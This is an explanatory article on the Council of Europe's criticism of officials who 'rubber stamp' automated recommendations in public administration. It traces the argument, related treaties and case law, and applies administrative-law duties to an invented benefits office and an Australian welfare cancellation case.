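# Token human involvement in automated government decisions: the Council of Europe's criticism and how to make oversight effective

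## Automated decisions and the duties of a public authority

Automated decision-making means making a decision wholly or partly by computer. Public authorities use it for benefit payments, permits, tax and fraud detection. Some systems make and carry out decisions without anyone considering the case. Others propose an outcome that an official then approves, and authorities often point to this official when people worry about decisions by machine. A 2018 study for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, criticised this arrangement because officials may do no more than "rubber stamp" the output. What an official's approval has to achieve depends on the authority's duties to the people it decides about, which apply whether or not it uses a computer.

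### Administrative decisions, and an invented benefits office

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2007)7* (2007), which contains a model code of good administration, defines an administrative decision as one that a public authority takes when exercising public power. Some of these decisions are general rules, such as bye-laws. Others concern particular people, such as decisions about a building permit, a school place or a pension. A private company also counts as a public authority if it exercises such powers to provide a public service.

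The Council of Europe's *The Administration and You* (2024), a handbook on the principles of administrative law that applies them to algorithms in its third edition, treats revoking an earlier decision as a new decision, but not carrying one out. When a decision is revoked, the person concerned therefore has all the usual protections again. This matters for benefits, where stopping a payment can look like mere bookkeeping.

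In a hypothetical benefits office, software sends 1,000 recommendations a month to stop a benefit. One official, who works 150 hours a month, signs them all, which leaves at most nine minutes for each case. Each time the official signs, they revoke an earlier decision to pay, so the office makes 1,000 administrative decisions a month, each about one person's income. When the payment system then cancels the transfer, it only carries out the official's decision.

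### From a single fact to a complete decision

How much of a process is automated does not determine how much is at stake. The Council of Europe gives the example of movement sensors in a roadside forest. When they detect a wild animal near the road, an electronic sign temporarily lowers the speed limit. No person takes part, but the system threatens nobody's fundamental rights. At a minimum, software supplies a fact, as when a program looks up a claimant's earnings in a tax register. This program does less than the forest sensors because it changes nothing by itself, but if the law ends the benefit at a fixed income, the figure it supplies decides the case.

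A score is the software's numerical estimate of how likely it is that a claimant has been overpaid or has committed fraud. It does not specify what the office should do, and an office might use scores only to choose which files an official opens first. A recommendation proposes a specific outcome, such as stopping a benefit. One case can pass through all of these stages, with a fact feeding into a score and the score triggering a recommendation. An error in the tax register can therefore lead to a proposal to stop someone's benefit.

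A decision is partly automated if an official formally takes it with the help of a system's output, and fully automated if it takes effect without a person considering the case. Wolswinkel (2022) makes much the same distinction between "supportive" and "determinative" systems in *Draft Comparative Study on Administrative Law and the Use of AI*, a survey he prepared for the Council of Europe. The invented office's decisions are partly automated, because the official's signature is formally the decision. Full automation can also help the person concerned. The Council of Europe mentions systems that could use data the state already holds to grant a benefit, including to people who never apply.

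### Fixed rules, learned models and language models

Some software applies fixed rules that people write in advance, such as recommending that a benefit be stopped if the recorded income exceeds the limit for three months in a row. Anyone who can read the rule can compare it with the statute. If the rule misstates the statute, it will be wrong in the same way for every claimant it affects. This is bad for the claimants, but it makes the mistake easier to find.

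Developers build a learned model from a large number of past cases, such as files in which investigators did or did not find an overpayment. A statistical procedure works out which features of a case went together with which result, and the model applies those patterns to new claimants. As Wolswinkel points out, nobody may have specified in advance how much weight each factor carries, and the model may be too complex for a person to fully understand. It can also pick up past unfairness. If investigators used to watch one group more closely than others, the files will contain more findings against that group, and the model will treat membership of the group, or something correlated with it, as a sign of risk.

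An authority can use a language model, the kind of learned model behind current chatbots, to draft its decisions. How far this automates a decision depends on what the authority asks the model to do. If an official has already decided and the model only words the letter, the model has no part in choosing the outcome. If the model reads the file and drafts a letter with an outcome and reasons, the draft is a recommendation, although it looks like a finished decision, and an official who signs it takes a partly automated decision. If the letter goes out without a person considering the case, the decision is fully automated. The Council of Europe handbook has no separate category for such drafts, but its definition of algorithmic decision-making covers them because it applies to any technology that supports or replaces a human decision. The handbook also warns that chatbots' answers may sound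 plausible and still be false or nonsensical. A drafted letter carries the same risk, and a fluent letter that cites a statute looks complete, whereas a bare score of 0.8 obviously needs interpreting.

### What the authority owes the person

The Council of Europe concludes that people should treat a decision made through an algorithmic system as if officials had made it, and that the authority remains responsible even when a private firm supplied the software. Wolswinkel received reports from 24 member states and found little administrative legislation aimed at automated decisions, and even less aimed at artificial intelligence. Courts relied instead on the general principles of administrative law. National law makes those principles binding, in forms that differ between countries, and the 2007 code offers a common wording for them.

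An authority must act within the law. Under Article 2 of the Council of Europe code, it may use a power only if the established facts and the applicable law entitle it to, and only for the purpose that the power serves. A mayor who refuses a bar licence because he owns the competing bar misuses his power, even if a proper decision might have had the same result. For the benefits office, establishing the facts is usually the harder part, but it also needs a lawful ground for revoking its own earlier decision. According to the Council of Europe, an authority may revoke a lawful award if the recipient had no legitimate expectation of keeping it, or if circumstances have changed and the public interest in ending it outweighs the recipient's interest in keeping it. An award that was unlawful from the start is easier to revoke, especially if the recipient supplied false information. The law therefore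 treats a claimant whose income has risen differently from one who should never have had the benefit, although the software's recommendation may be worded the same in both cases.

Some statutes leave the authority no choice, such as one that ends a benefit at a certain age. Others give it discretion, a legal power to choose between several lawful outcomes based on the circumstances of the case. For example, the office might be free to stop the benefit, reduce it, or continue it for another month while the claimant looks for a missing document. Where the law gives such a choice, the authority has to make it, and Article 5 of the Council of Europe code requires it to keep a proper balance between the harm its decision does and the purpose it pursues. Lawyers call it fettering of discretion when an authority applies a rule or a system's output so rigidly that it never makes the choice, and unlawful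 delegation when it lets someone or something else exercise a power that the law gave to it.

A public authority may consider only relevant matters when it makes a decision. The Council of Europe reads this duty as also requiring the authority to take every relevant factor into account and give it proper weight. For a means-tested benefit, the authority must therefore consider a claimant's savings but not the reputation of her street. An official can check the list of factors when a system uses fixed rules, but this may be impossible with a learned model because, as Wolswinkel notes, the factors the model uses to tell people apart can be legally irrelevant, forbidden or unknown.

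The authority must also give the person a hearing before it decides, though a letter will often be enough. Under Article 14 of the Council of Europe code, this duty applies when the authority intends to take an individual decision that will directly and adversely affect someone's rights, unless a hearing is manifestly unnecessary. For the hearing to be useful, the authority should disclose the facts, evidence and legal basis for the decision it intends to take. A claimant may know that the second salary in the register belongs to someone with the same name, or that the money was a loan from her sister, but the software may have no field for either explanation. In that case, according to the Council of Europe, the authority should provide another way for the person to present facts and arguments.

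The authority must also tell the person, in simple and clear language, the legal and factual grounds for the decision, at least where it affects individual rights. When a decision rests on an algorithm, the Council of Europe asks for an explanation of the logic of both the system and the particular decision, and it regards a general description of how the system works as insufficient. A claimant who learns only that "a risk model" identified her file cannot tell whether to send in a payslip, a lease or a medical certificate.

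Reviewers also rely on the reasons given for a decision. A person who disagrees with a decision should be able to ask the authority for an internal review, complain to an independent body such as an ombudsperson, and go to court. In some countries a court cannot replace a discretionary decision with its own, so the authority itself has to correct a decision that is lawful but poor. Where an algorithm contributed to the decision, the Council of Europe adds a right to request human review. To use that right, the person must know that an algorithm was involved.

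### The Council of Europe and the force of its texts

The Council of Europe, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, is a separate organisation from the European Union, although all 27 EU member states belong to it. The similarly named European Council is the EU body in which representatives of the member states set the Union's general political direction. The EU can pass legislation that applies directly in its member states, such as the General Data Protection Regulation. The Council of Europe cannot, but it draws up treaties that bind the states that ratify them and issues non-binding recommendations.

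The Council of Europe's most important treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. All 46 member states have joined it, and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights bind the states concerned. The Convention applies to decisions by benefits offices, although it contains no code of administrative procedure. The Council of Europe handbook reports the case of Ms Nagy, who lost her Hungarian disability pension after a change in the law. The withdrawal was lawful and served a legitimate purpose, but the court found it disproportionate because it took away a vulnerable person's only significant income without any transitional arrangement. In a British case, Ms Tsfayo was refused backdated housing benefit and appealed to a review board of the same local authority. The court found a violation of her right to a fair hearing because the board was not independent of the authority.

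Two treaties that deal more directly with computers are not yet fully available. Convention 108, on data protection, has given people rights over their personal data since 1981. An amended version, Convention 108+, adds a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing without having one's views considered. It needs 38 ratifications to enter into force and had 34 in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026).

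The other is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explained in September that the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe member states. The European Union is not a member state, so all three of those ratifications are still missing. Meanwhile, signatories must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, a much weaker obligation than carrying it out.

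The 2007 code is a recommendation, as is the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1* (2026), which recommends that governments provide for "meaningful human oversight" of AI systems to prevent discrimination. Recommendations carry political and moral authority because the member states' governments adopt them together, and a national court may find them persuasive. The Council of Europe handbook has even less authority. It explains the adopted texts, and its authors alone are responsible for its opinions. Its advice on algorithms goes well beyond the wording of the 2007 code, which mentions electronic processing only in connection with privacy. To hold the benefits office to that advice, a claimant will need to find the same duty in national law, in the European Convention on Human Rights or, within the Union, in European Union law.

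## The Council of Europe's argument against token human involvement

The "rubber stamp" criticism comes from work on internet platforms. For 2016 and 2017, the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe's member states, ordered a study of algorithms and human rights. A committee of 13 experts on internet intermediaries, mostly academics and government officials, carried out the study, with Ben Wagner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business as rapporteur. The Council of Europe published it as *Algorithms and Human Rights* (2018). It covers subjects from policing to elections and has only a few sentences on people who approve what a computer proposes.

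The example in those sentences is a person who removes content from a social media platform. Ministers and administrative officials appear 17 pages later, in a passage on remedies for human rights violations. Anyone who cites the study against a benefits office is therefore combining two passages. The Council of Europe has adopted neither as its own position, and according to the imprint, the opinions are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect official policy. The experts do give a reason for combining the passages. They note that European authorities already automate decisions in social security, tax, health care and justice, and they hold public decision-making to a higher standard of transparency and accountability than private decision-making.

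### The argument in five steps

The experts never set out their argument in numbered form, and they leave the last step largely to the reader. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The person who formally takes the decision often lacks the time, context or skills to decide the individual case properly.
2. This person therefore tends to approve what the system has prepared.
3. Someone who has merely approved an output cannot give a reasoned argument for this outcome in this case.
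4. The right to an effective remedy implies a reasoned and individual decision by someone who has discretion.
5. A formal signature therefore does not cure the harm that automation does to the person's right to a remedy.

Suppose the software in the invented benefits office gives a claimant a high risk score because a register lists her as earning the salary of someone else with the same name. The official signs the decision, her benefit stops, and she asks why. The official can repeat the score but cannot explain why it justifies stopping her benefit. She does not learn which fact to dispute, and a reviewer has no reasoning to examine, just as if nobody had signed the decision.

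### Haste and deference

The argument's first step is a claim about working conditions, for which the experts offer little evidence. They write only that people "may often" end up approving prepared decisions. For content moderators, they rely on press reports of considerable time pressure and minimal instructions. For courts, they warn that judges with heavy caseloads could leave decisions to software not developed for that purpose, because it seems more objective than they are. They give no figures on how long officials spend on a benefit or tax case.

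A follow-up article, *Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner, 2019), looks at border police and drivers of partly self-driving cars, who are nominally in charge of systems they cannot correct in time. Border police use software that combines airline passenger records with social media data to estimate who might be a criminal. According to the EU border agency Frontex, which Wagner cites, a guard has an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. The driver of a partly self-driving car needs about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is too long in most emergencies.

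The official in the benefits office has up to nine minutes per case, so the comparison is loose. That may be enough time to notice that the salary in the register belongs to someone with a different date of birth, but not to write to the claimant and wait for her answer. An authority can address each shortage the experts list by hiring more staff, giving officials access to the full file and to the claimant, and training them. The first step therefore describes a bad arrangement that an authority can change, not the situation of every official who works with software.

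Wagner's border example suggests that officials may also lack the authority to reject a system's output, an obstacle missing from the 2018 list. He thinks it highly unlikely that an officer would ignore a lead from the system, partly because the police use the searches to calibrate it. Even an officer with plenty of time and skill would search the passenger if the organisation needed the result. Wagner's evidence is thin, since he relies on conversations with people who know the practice. But the same problem would arise in any office where officials need special permission to reject a recommendation, and giving them more time would help little.

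The second step does not follow from the first alone, since an overworked official could also reject doubtful recommendations or put them aside. Officials are likely to approve because approving takes the least effort and because, as the Council of Europe experts observe, people often believe that algorithms make neutral predictions. Their example is parole in the United States, where many states worried about judges' bias and required the use of software that predicts reoffending. An investigation then found that the software was biased against Black people. A high approval rate does not prove that officials defer to a system, because a careful official would also approve every correct recommendation. Measuring how strongly officials defer requires experiments on automation bias.

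### Whether the official can give reasons

The experts are cautious until the third step of their argument, where they write that no human being will be able to give a reasoned argument for a decision, whether it is fully or partly automated. This is too strong. If software applies a fixed rule that ends a benefit when income exceeds a limit for three months, an official who looks at the case for ten seconds can give the complete reason: the limit, the three monthly income figures and the statute.

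With a learned model whose score depends on many correlated features, however, the official may have no way to translate the score into legally relevant facts. The experts say that opacity is often a design choice, not a technical necessity, so how far the third step holds depends partly on what software the authority buys. The third step also holds for transparent software if the law leaves the office a choice. The three income figures show that the office is allowed to act, but not why it stopped the benefit instead of reducing it.

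This step is no longer literally true, because an official can now use a language model to attach fluent reasons to any outcome within seconds. But the official still cannot vouch for those reasons. If nobody compared the letter with the file, its reasons played no part in the official's approval.

One objection is that officials without computers also decide in haste and justify their decisions afterwards. An official might dislike a claimant from the first page of the file and then look for a legal ground to stop the payment. The experts acknowledge repeated findings of racial, class and gender bias in human hiring decisions, and they accept that nobody can compare the quality of human and algorithmic decisions without knowing how people decide. They even support their view that human decision-making is special by citing a 1974 article by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman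 that is famous for cataloguing systematic errors in human judgement.

The Council of Europe does recognize that people can contribute tacit knowledge and an understanding of unwritten norms, which let them notice an exceptional case where a rule technically applies but leads to the wrong result. For example, an official may see that the large deposit in a claimant's account is money her family collected for a funeral. People and algorithms also make different mistakes, so one may catch what the other misses.

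Both advantages depend on the official looking at the case. The objection therefore shows that a decision does not deserve trust simply because a person made it, and an official who decides on a hunch fails the claimant too. But it does not justify an authority in relying on a signature, because an official who has not considered the case adds neither tacit knowledge nor an independent check. Even reasons that an official writes afterwards can be useful if the official has to test them against the file and can still change the outcome.

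### What an effective remedy requires

The fourth step rests on Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which gives everyone whose Convention rights have been violated the right to an effective remedy before a national authority. The experts infer from this a right to a reasoned and individual decision, though they cite no judgment that supports it. They say a judge, minister or official with training and a margin of discretion must analyse the specific context and consider whether the interference with someone's rights is proportionate.

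Article 13 covers only Convention rights, so it does not apply to every dispute about a permit or a payment. It often covers benefits, since the Council of Europe handbook on administrative law lists social security among the matters where Convention rights will be relevant. A bigger problem for the argument is that a remedy comes after the decision. The experts themselves accept that a computer may give the first answer to a complaint, as long as the person can then seek a higher internal review and finally go to court. If they are right, a token signature on the original decision does not by itself breach Article 13, provided that someone properly considers the case later.

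An authority could reply that its officials may sign quickly because the review will correct any mistakes. This is reasonable for minor decisions that are easy to reverse, but much less so when a claimant has to live without an income until the review is over. A review also helps only those who ask for one, and the experts point out that people may not know that an automated decision has affected them or whom to contact about it. For a public authority, the ordinary administrative law duties to give reasons and exercise discretion apply when it makes the decision, so they are a firmer basis for the fourth step than Article 13.

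With that repair, the argument supports the limited conclusion that a signature is not enough. It does not follow that the authority should get rid of the official or the software. The experts think blaming the algorithm is too simple and want people to examine the decision-making process around it.

Wagner later went further, arguing that token involvement can leave people worse off than open automation. He uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people only rubber-stamp decisions that are otherwise fully automated. Special rules for purely automated decisions then do not apply, because a person formally took part, and that person may also take the blame. In his view, the driver in a self-driving car is there to reassure the public and to be liable after an accident. The official who signs 1,000 recommendations a month could serve the same purposes. How much protection the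 claimant loses depends on whether regulators and courts check that the official actually reviewed the case.

### From the experts to the governments

According to the Council of Europe's record of a 2017 meeting, the committee's members agreed to end their study with concrete proposals for governments and to suggest further work towards common standards. A new expert committee, which included two of the same members, took up the subject in 2018.

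The new committee produced a study by the legal scholar Karen Yeung, *Responsibility and AI* (2019). Wagner had focused on the person who signs, but Yeung concentrated on those who design, deploy and profit from a system. She concluded that states must hold them responsible for its harmful effects. If governments followed this advice, a benefits office could not shift the blame for a badly designed process to the official at the end of it. Yeung's study, like the 2018 one, reflects only its author's opinions.

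The committee also wrote a draft recommendation, published as the Council of Europe's *Addressing the impacts of Algorithms on Human Rights* (2018). The final recommendation came out on 8 April 2020 (CPO Magazine, *Council of Europe Drawing the Lines on Algorithmic Decision Making*). It asked the 47 member states at the time to take a "precautionary" approach and to adopt legislation, policies and practices that keep algorithmic systems from violating human rights (ITPro, *Council of Europe urges a "precautionary" approach to algorithmic systems*). A declaration on social services followed in 2021. Neither the recommendation nor the declaration is legally binding, but unlike the expert studies, both come from the governments collectively.

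### Where the "token gesture" test comes from

Wolswinkel's 2022 comparative study brought the criticism into administrative law. He calls the distinction between systems that support a decision and systems that determine it somewhat artificial, because a supportive system may in practice determine the outcome when officials lack expertise or time. His reasoning is close to the first two steps of the 2018 argument, but he applies it directly to public authorities.

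Wolswinkel also raises the possibility of unlawful delegation. This fault exists as soon as the official signs, whether or not anyone complains, so it avoids the timing problem that weakens the argument from Article 13. He sees a risk of fettered discretion too, but according to the literature he reviews, there are also benefits when officials apply policies consistently, with exceptions for unusual cases. Software can help with consistency.

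Wolswinkel reports the view that a public body may lawfully use automated decision-making only if its officials can show that their oversight was meaningful and more than "just a token gesture". They must have had the authority and competence to change the decision, and they must have considered all the relevant data. He took this test from a 2019 article by the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe, who drew on guidance from the EU's data protection authorities about the General Data Protection Regulation.

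In data protection law, these words help to establish whether a decision rests solely on automated processing, in which case special restrictions apply. Cobbe used them to ask whether an authority has exercised its own power. An official's involvement might take a decision outside the data protection restrictions without showing that the official considered everything the benefits statute requires. Compared with the 2018 list, the test adds that officials should have the authority to change the outcome and should show what they did. The test is not binding in this form, since Wolswinkel was summarising a scholar's proposal and his study carries the usual disclaimer. Claimants usually could not rely on a special statute instead, because only 9 of the 24 states in his survey had legislation on automated decision-making in administrative procedures.

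His study was preparatory work for the 2024 edition of the Council of Europe handbook, *The Administration and You*. The handbook notes that machines cannot be held accountable and calls for additional safeguards because authorities have so much more power than the people they decide about. Its first principle, lawfulness, says that both the content of a decision and the way it is taken should have a basis in law, so an office must be able to justify both its decisions and how it uses recommendations. The third and fourth principles are the duties to consider only relevant matters and to act proportionately. An official who never opens the file cannot know whether stopping a benefit would be excessive for the claimant.

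The Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and AI* followed in April 2026. It is a practical guide for officials and policymakers without much prior knowledge of either subject, prepared between September 2024 and October 2025 by a drafting group under the Steering Committee for Human Rights. It applies the European Convention on Human Rights and the European Social Charter, a treaty on social and economic rights, to the uses of AI in public governance, sector by sector. It does not predict how courts will decide future cases. The choice of these treaties helps claimants because both already apply to AI, even in states that have not joined the newer Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence.

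### What the two newer treaties require

The Framework Convention contains no duty to have a person oversee individual decisions, although its early drafts did. Amoroso (2025) traces the duty's removal in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention*. In 2021 the preparatory committee wanted a mandatory right to human review of public-sector decisions that an AI system takes or informs. This would have covered the benefits office, where the software only makes recommendations. The drafts of June 2022 and January 2023 still contained a right to human review of decisions that AI takes or substantially informs. By July 2023 the draft included only an option to deal with a human "where appropriate". By December the negotiators had reduced this to a bracketed mention of the importance of human review, which they left out of the final text.

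The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights and its Parliamentary Assembly called for human review in spring 2024 but did not secure it. The reasons are uncertain because the drafting group met in private, but Amoroso relays reports that the United States opposed any binding language on human involvement. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, concluded from the available documents that the negotiators had weakened the protection.

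Article 8 mentions oversight, but in the sense of audits, review boards and supervisory authorities. That leaves Article 15, which requires "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" where an AI system significantly affects human rights. The official explanatory report says that where a system takes or substantially informs a decision affecting human rights, these guarantees should, for example, include human review before or after the decision. It adds that, where appropriate, the people responsible should have the necessary competence, training and authority. The list does not mention time, the first of the shortages in the 2018 study, so an office could train its official well and grant full authority to reject recommendations, but still allow only nine seconds per case.

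The Council of Europe (2024) states in its explanatory report that the document is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. Amoroso concludes that it can help to clarify the vague wording of Article 15, but that the word "should" does not create an obligation. He instead looks for an obligation in general human rights law, which requires states to take active steps to protect people's rights. He argues that AI systems make strange errors because they detect statistical patterns without understanding them, while people make different kinds of errors and can often prevent the harm. This argument holds only if people notice the system's errors, which the 2018 experts doubted. Amoroso therefore argues that effective oversight depends on the design of the system, the competence of the staff and the organisation around them.

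The Framework Convention is not yet in force. Once it is, a conference of the participating states will begin work. According to Portfolio, the conference would interpret the treaty and monitor how states carry it out. It will not be a court, but it could eventually treat human review as a normal part of Article 15.

Convention 108+, the updated data protection treaty, is more specific. It gives people a right to have their views considered, but only in significant decisions based *solely* on automated processing. Read literally, this does not cover a decision that an official has signed. The right also does not expressly require a human to make the decision.

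Wolswinkel also lists two other rights in the treaty whose wording does not include "solely". People may ask for the reasoning behind data processing when an authority applies the results to them, and they may object to the processing unless the authority shows legitimate grounds that override their interests. The claimant with the namesake could therefore ask for the reasoning behind her score even though an official signed the decision. This treaty's explanatory report also carries more weight than the AI treaty's because, as Amoroso notes, the Committee of Ministers expressly endorsed it.

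In May 2026, Convention 108+ needed four more ratifications to enter into force. The Council of Europe explains that it will enter into force only for the countries that have ratified it, so the claimant will be able to rely on these rights only if her country is one of them.

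## Deciding whether the law requires a person to decide

Whether an official has to take a particular decision about a claimant depends mostly on the statute that gives the authority its power. The expert studies and treaties do not settle this. An authority should work it out before asking anyone to check recommendations, because the answer determines the official's job. If the law leaves nothing to judge, the authority can automate openly and use its staff to deal with disputed facts. But if the law calls for someone's judgement, a person has to exercise it rather than just sign the software's recommendation, even when the software is accurate.

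Four questions usually settle the matter:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does a statute permit automation? | The computer's output can count as the authority's decision, but all its other duties remain. | Full automation may be unlawful, or the output may not count as a decision at all. |
| Does the statute name who must decide? | That person must decide, or someone who may lawfully act for them. | The authority can choose who decides, within the general rules on delegation. |
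| Does the statute confer discretion? | Someone must be able to make the choice for this claimant, even if a policy guides it. | Software can apply the rule once the facts are right. |
| Does the system settle the outcome, and not just a fact? | The system needs a legal basis for deciding, and it must leave room for any discretion. | The authority must make sure the fact is right and make any remaining choice itself. |

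### Whether a computer may decide at all

Many statutes expressly allow computers to make decisions. Huggins, in *Addressing Disconnection* (2021), lists more than 20 in Australia, on subjects from social security to citizenship. In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to take benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Daly, in *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, doubts how much such provisions achieve, because the authority must still comply with the rest of administrative law. For example, an office that is allowed to let a computer stop a benefit must still hear the claimant first.

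If the law does not permit a computer to decide, a court may find that no decision was made. The Australian tax office sent a taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, a letter that appeared to accept a lump sum as full settlement of his debt, including interest. He paid, and the tax office then demanded more interest. An official had entered some details into a template, and a computer had generated the letter. In 2018, two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court held that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest, because producing the letter did not involve "a mental process of reaching a conclusion". Justice Kerr dissented, observing that complex decisions without any human mental process were rapidly becoming unexceptional.

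Requiring a mental process hurt the person who had relied on the letter in this case, even though it sounds like a protection against machines. Huggins warns more broadly that if courts can review only decisions with human input, each step towards automation puts more of the government's work beyond their reach. An official who signs without reading creates a similar problem. If the claimant argues that nobody decided to stop her benefit, the office could reply that she therefore has no decision to challenge. A statute that treats the computer's output as a decision avoids this dispute. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

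### Unlawful delegation

A statute may give a power to a minister or a director who could never read every file. In the *Carltona* case of 1943, the English Court of Appeal held that officials may decide in a minister's name, because the minister answers to Parliament for what they do. *Administrative law and the machines of government* (Cobbe, 2019) cites this case and several others that distinguish lawful help from unlawful delegation.

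In a case decided in 1970, a company called Lavender had applied to dig gravel on farmland. The housing minister had the power to decide, but his policy was to refuse such applications whenever the agriculture minister objected. He signed the refusal himself, but the court overturned it because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. An official who stops a benefit whenever the software recommends it is in much the same position as the housing minister.

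Two film cases from the 1920s suggest that an authority can lawfully rely on outside advice if it keeps the final decision. One licensing authority prohibited cinemas from showing any film that the British Board of Film Censors had not approved, and the court held that the authority had handed its own power to the board. London County Council imposed nearly the same condition but kept the power to allow an unapproved film, and the court upheld the condition.

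The comparison with software is imperfect, since a computer program cannot hold a legal power as a minister or a board can. It helps to ask who chose the program's rules. Williams (2021), in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, warns that private suppliers may make policy choices that look technical. If a supplier decides that a risk score of 0.7 is enough to stop a benefit, the supplier has made a decision that the law left to the office. The office can avoid this by setting the threshold itself and recording its reasons.

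The rule against delegation may also be too weak for this purpose. Butler argues in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* that the rule has become permissive, making extensive delegation within government easier, and questions whether it still suits algorithmic decisions. The reason for the *Carltona* rule does not easily apply to programs, because a minister cannot question a program or move it to another job, as he can with an official who acted in his name.

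### Discretion, and how an authority fetters it

In a statute, "may" often signals discretion and "must" a duty. But a duty can depend on a condition that needs judgement, as when an office must stop a benefit unless the claimant has made reasonable efforts to find work. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for Australian officials who commission new legislation, gives "reasonable efforts" as an example of an evaluative decision, along with whether someone is a fit and proper person and whether an action is in the public interest. Australian Senate committees check whether a bill would let a computer make such decisions, and whether the system might apply fixed criteria to cases that officials should decide on their merits.

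Having a policy does not by itself fetter discretion. British Oxygen, a gas supplier, had spent more than £4 million on cylinders costing about £20 each and applied for an investment grant. The ministry's policy was to refuse grants for items costing less than £25. In 1970 the House of Lords held that an authority handling many applications may adopt such a policy, as long as it is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A policy is fairer than letting each official improvise, because people in the same position get the same answer and can find out in advance what it will be.

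However, a policy that allows exceptions is not enough if officials never make them. In *Collymore*, a 1995 case that Cobbe also cites, an English county council's policy allowed discretionary student grants in exceptional circumstances, but the council had rejected every appeal for years. The court found that the council had applied the policy too rigidly. A benefits office could face the same criticism if its officials are allowed to reject recommendations but never do.

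The courts demand varying degrees of flexibility, which Williams describes as a spectrum. At one end, a policy may be only one factor among many. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took this approach in *Loomis*, which concerned COMPAS, software that estimates the risk of reoffending. Judges may consider the score in sentencing, but it may not be the determining factor, and they must explain what else independently supports the sentence. English courts accepted formulas for calculating disability support partly because councils used them only as a starting point. At the other end, in *EK (Ivory Coast)*, the Court of Appeal allowed the Home Office to apply its student visa rules almost automatically, even though a college's administrative error had caused the applicant's problem.

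Williams fears that automation will make authorities more rigid. A claimant may get less individual treatment from a model that uses hundreds of personal details than from an official who has a crude rule but is free to depart from it. Williams contrasts such predictions with precision medicine. The cancer drug vemurafenib works only for patients whose tumour has a particular mutation, so doctors test each patient before prescribing it. When a model predicts that a claimant belongs to a high-risk group, there may be no comparable test of whether she fits the prediction.

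### When the system only establishes a fact

Many statutes have the form "if X has happened, the authority may or must do Y". If an automated system establishes X, the authority still decides on Y, at least formally. But the authority has no power to act unless X is true, so a benefits office cannot avoid responsibility for a wrong income figure by calling it mere information.

Williams expects fixed rules to make this part of a decision easier to review, because programmers have to spell out criteria that an official might apply without noticing. With a learned model, it is less clear what counts as a reliable finding. She gives the example of a system that looks for the 14 suns among 23 shapes. It selects seven shapes, four of which are suns, so it finds 29 per cent of the suns and 57 per cent of its selections are correct. If the suns were overpaid claimants, three of the seven people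 selected would not have been overpaid. An office might accept that error rate when choosing which files to open, but not when stopping payments.

Some duties concern the choice of system, so checking individual cases cannot fulfil them. Police in South Wales used facial recognition to look for people on a watchlist, and two people, including at least one police officer, had to agree before anyone acted on a match. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal did not think this was enough to meet the force's equality duty. People also make mistakes when they identify faces, and the force had not found out whether the software was biased.

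### The invented office, with and without a hardship clause

Suppose a statute lets the invented benefits office use a computer, gives the power to the office as a whole, and ends the benefit when a claimant's income exceeds a fixed limit for three months. The law leaves no choice, so when the software establishes the income, it also determines the outcome. The statute does not require a person to decide, so the office could drop the official's 1,000 signatures a month.

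The office must still give the claimant who has a namesake a hearing before it stops her payment. If 100 claimants a month dispute the figures, an official who deals only with them has 90 minutes for each case instead of nine.

Suppose the statute also says that the office "may continue payment in cases of special hardship". The software can still calculate incomes and list the claimants who are over the limit, but being over the limit no longer means that payment must stop. Someone has to judge whether a claimant's hardship is special and, if so, whether to keep paying her. If the statute gives this choice to the director, the office also needs to check that the director may authorise the official to make it.

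The office might want to refer only some of the cases to the official. If 200 claimants a month report something that could amount to hardship, the official has 45 minutes for each of them. Whether the computer may stop the other 800 payments depends on the wording of the statute. If claimants have to apply for the exception, the office can probably stop payments to those who knew about it and did not apply. If the office must consider hardship in every case, it cannot assume that claimants who report nothing would suffer none, and one official with nine minutes per case may not be enough.

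Guidelines can help with either version. The office could say that an eviction notice normally counts as special hardship, as long as the official also considers claimants whose difficulties the guidelines do not cover.

### A choice that nobody made

Something close to the second version happened in Australia. Since 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised unemployed people who repeatedly miss appointments or fail to complete other compulsory tasks. In its last phase, a person loses one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. After the third, the payment ends, and they have to wait four weeks and reapply.

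Until April 2022, the statute said that the head of the employment department "must" impose the penalty if the person had persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official could decide that cancelling the payment was the wrong response. The government's explanation of the bill gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day.

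Nobody changed the software after the amendment. The department explained that it had planned no changes because it understood the amendment to describe existing practice. Officials at Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, still considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse, and when they recorded that there was none, the system immediately cancelled the payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that neither the officials nor the system had made the choice that the amendment introduced, and that 964 people had lost their payments unlawfully by July 2024.

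Officials did consider each case rather than blindly approving a computer's proposal, but they considered only the question of the excuse. Another section of the same Act lets the head of the department use computer programs and treats their decisions as the head's own, but a computer deciding in the head's name must still exercise the discretion. The Ombudsman's finding is an opinion, not a court judgment, though it carries weight because the department had itself reported the problem and paused the cancellations.

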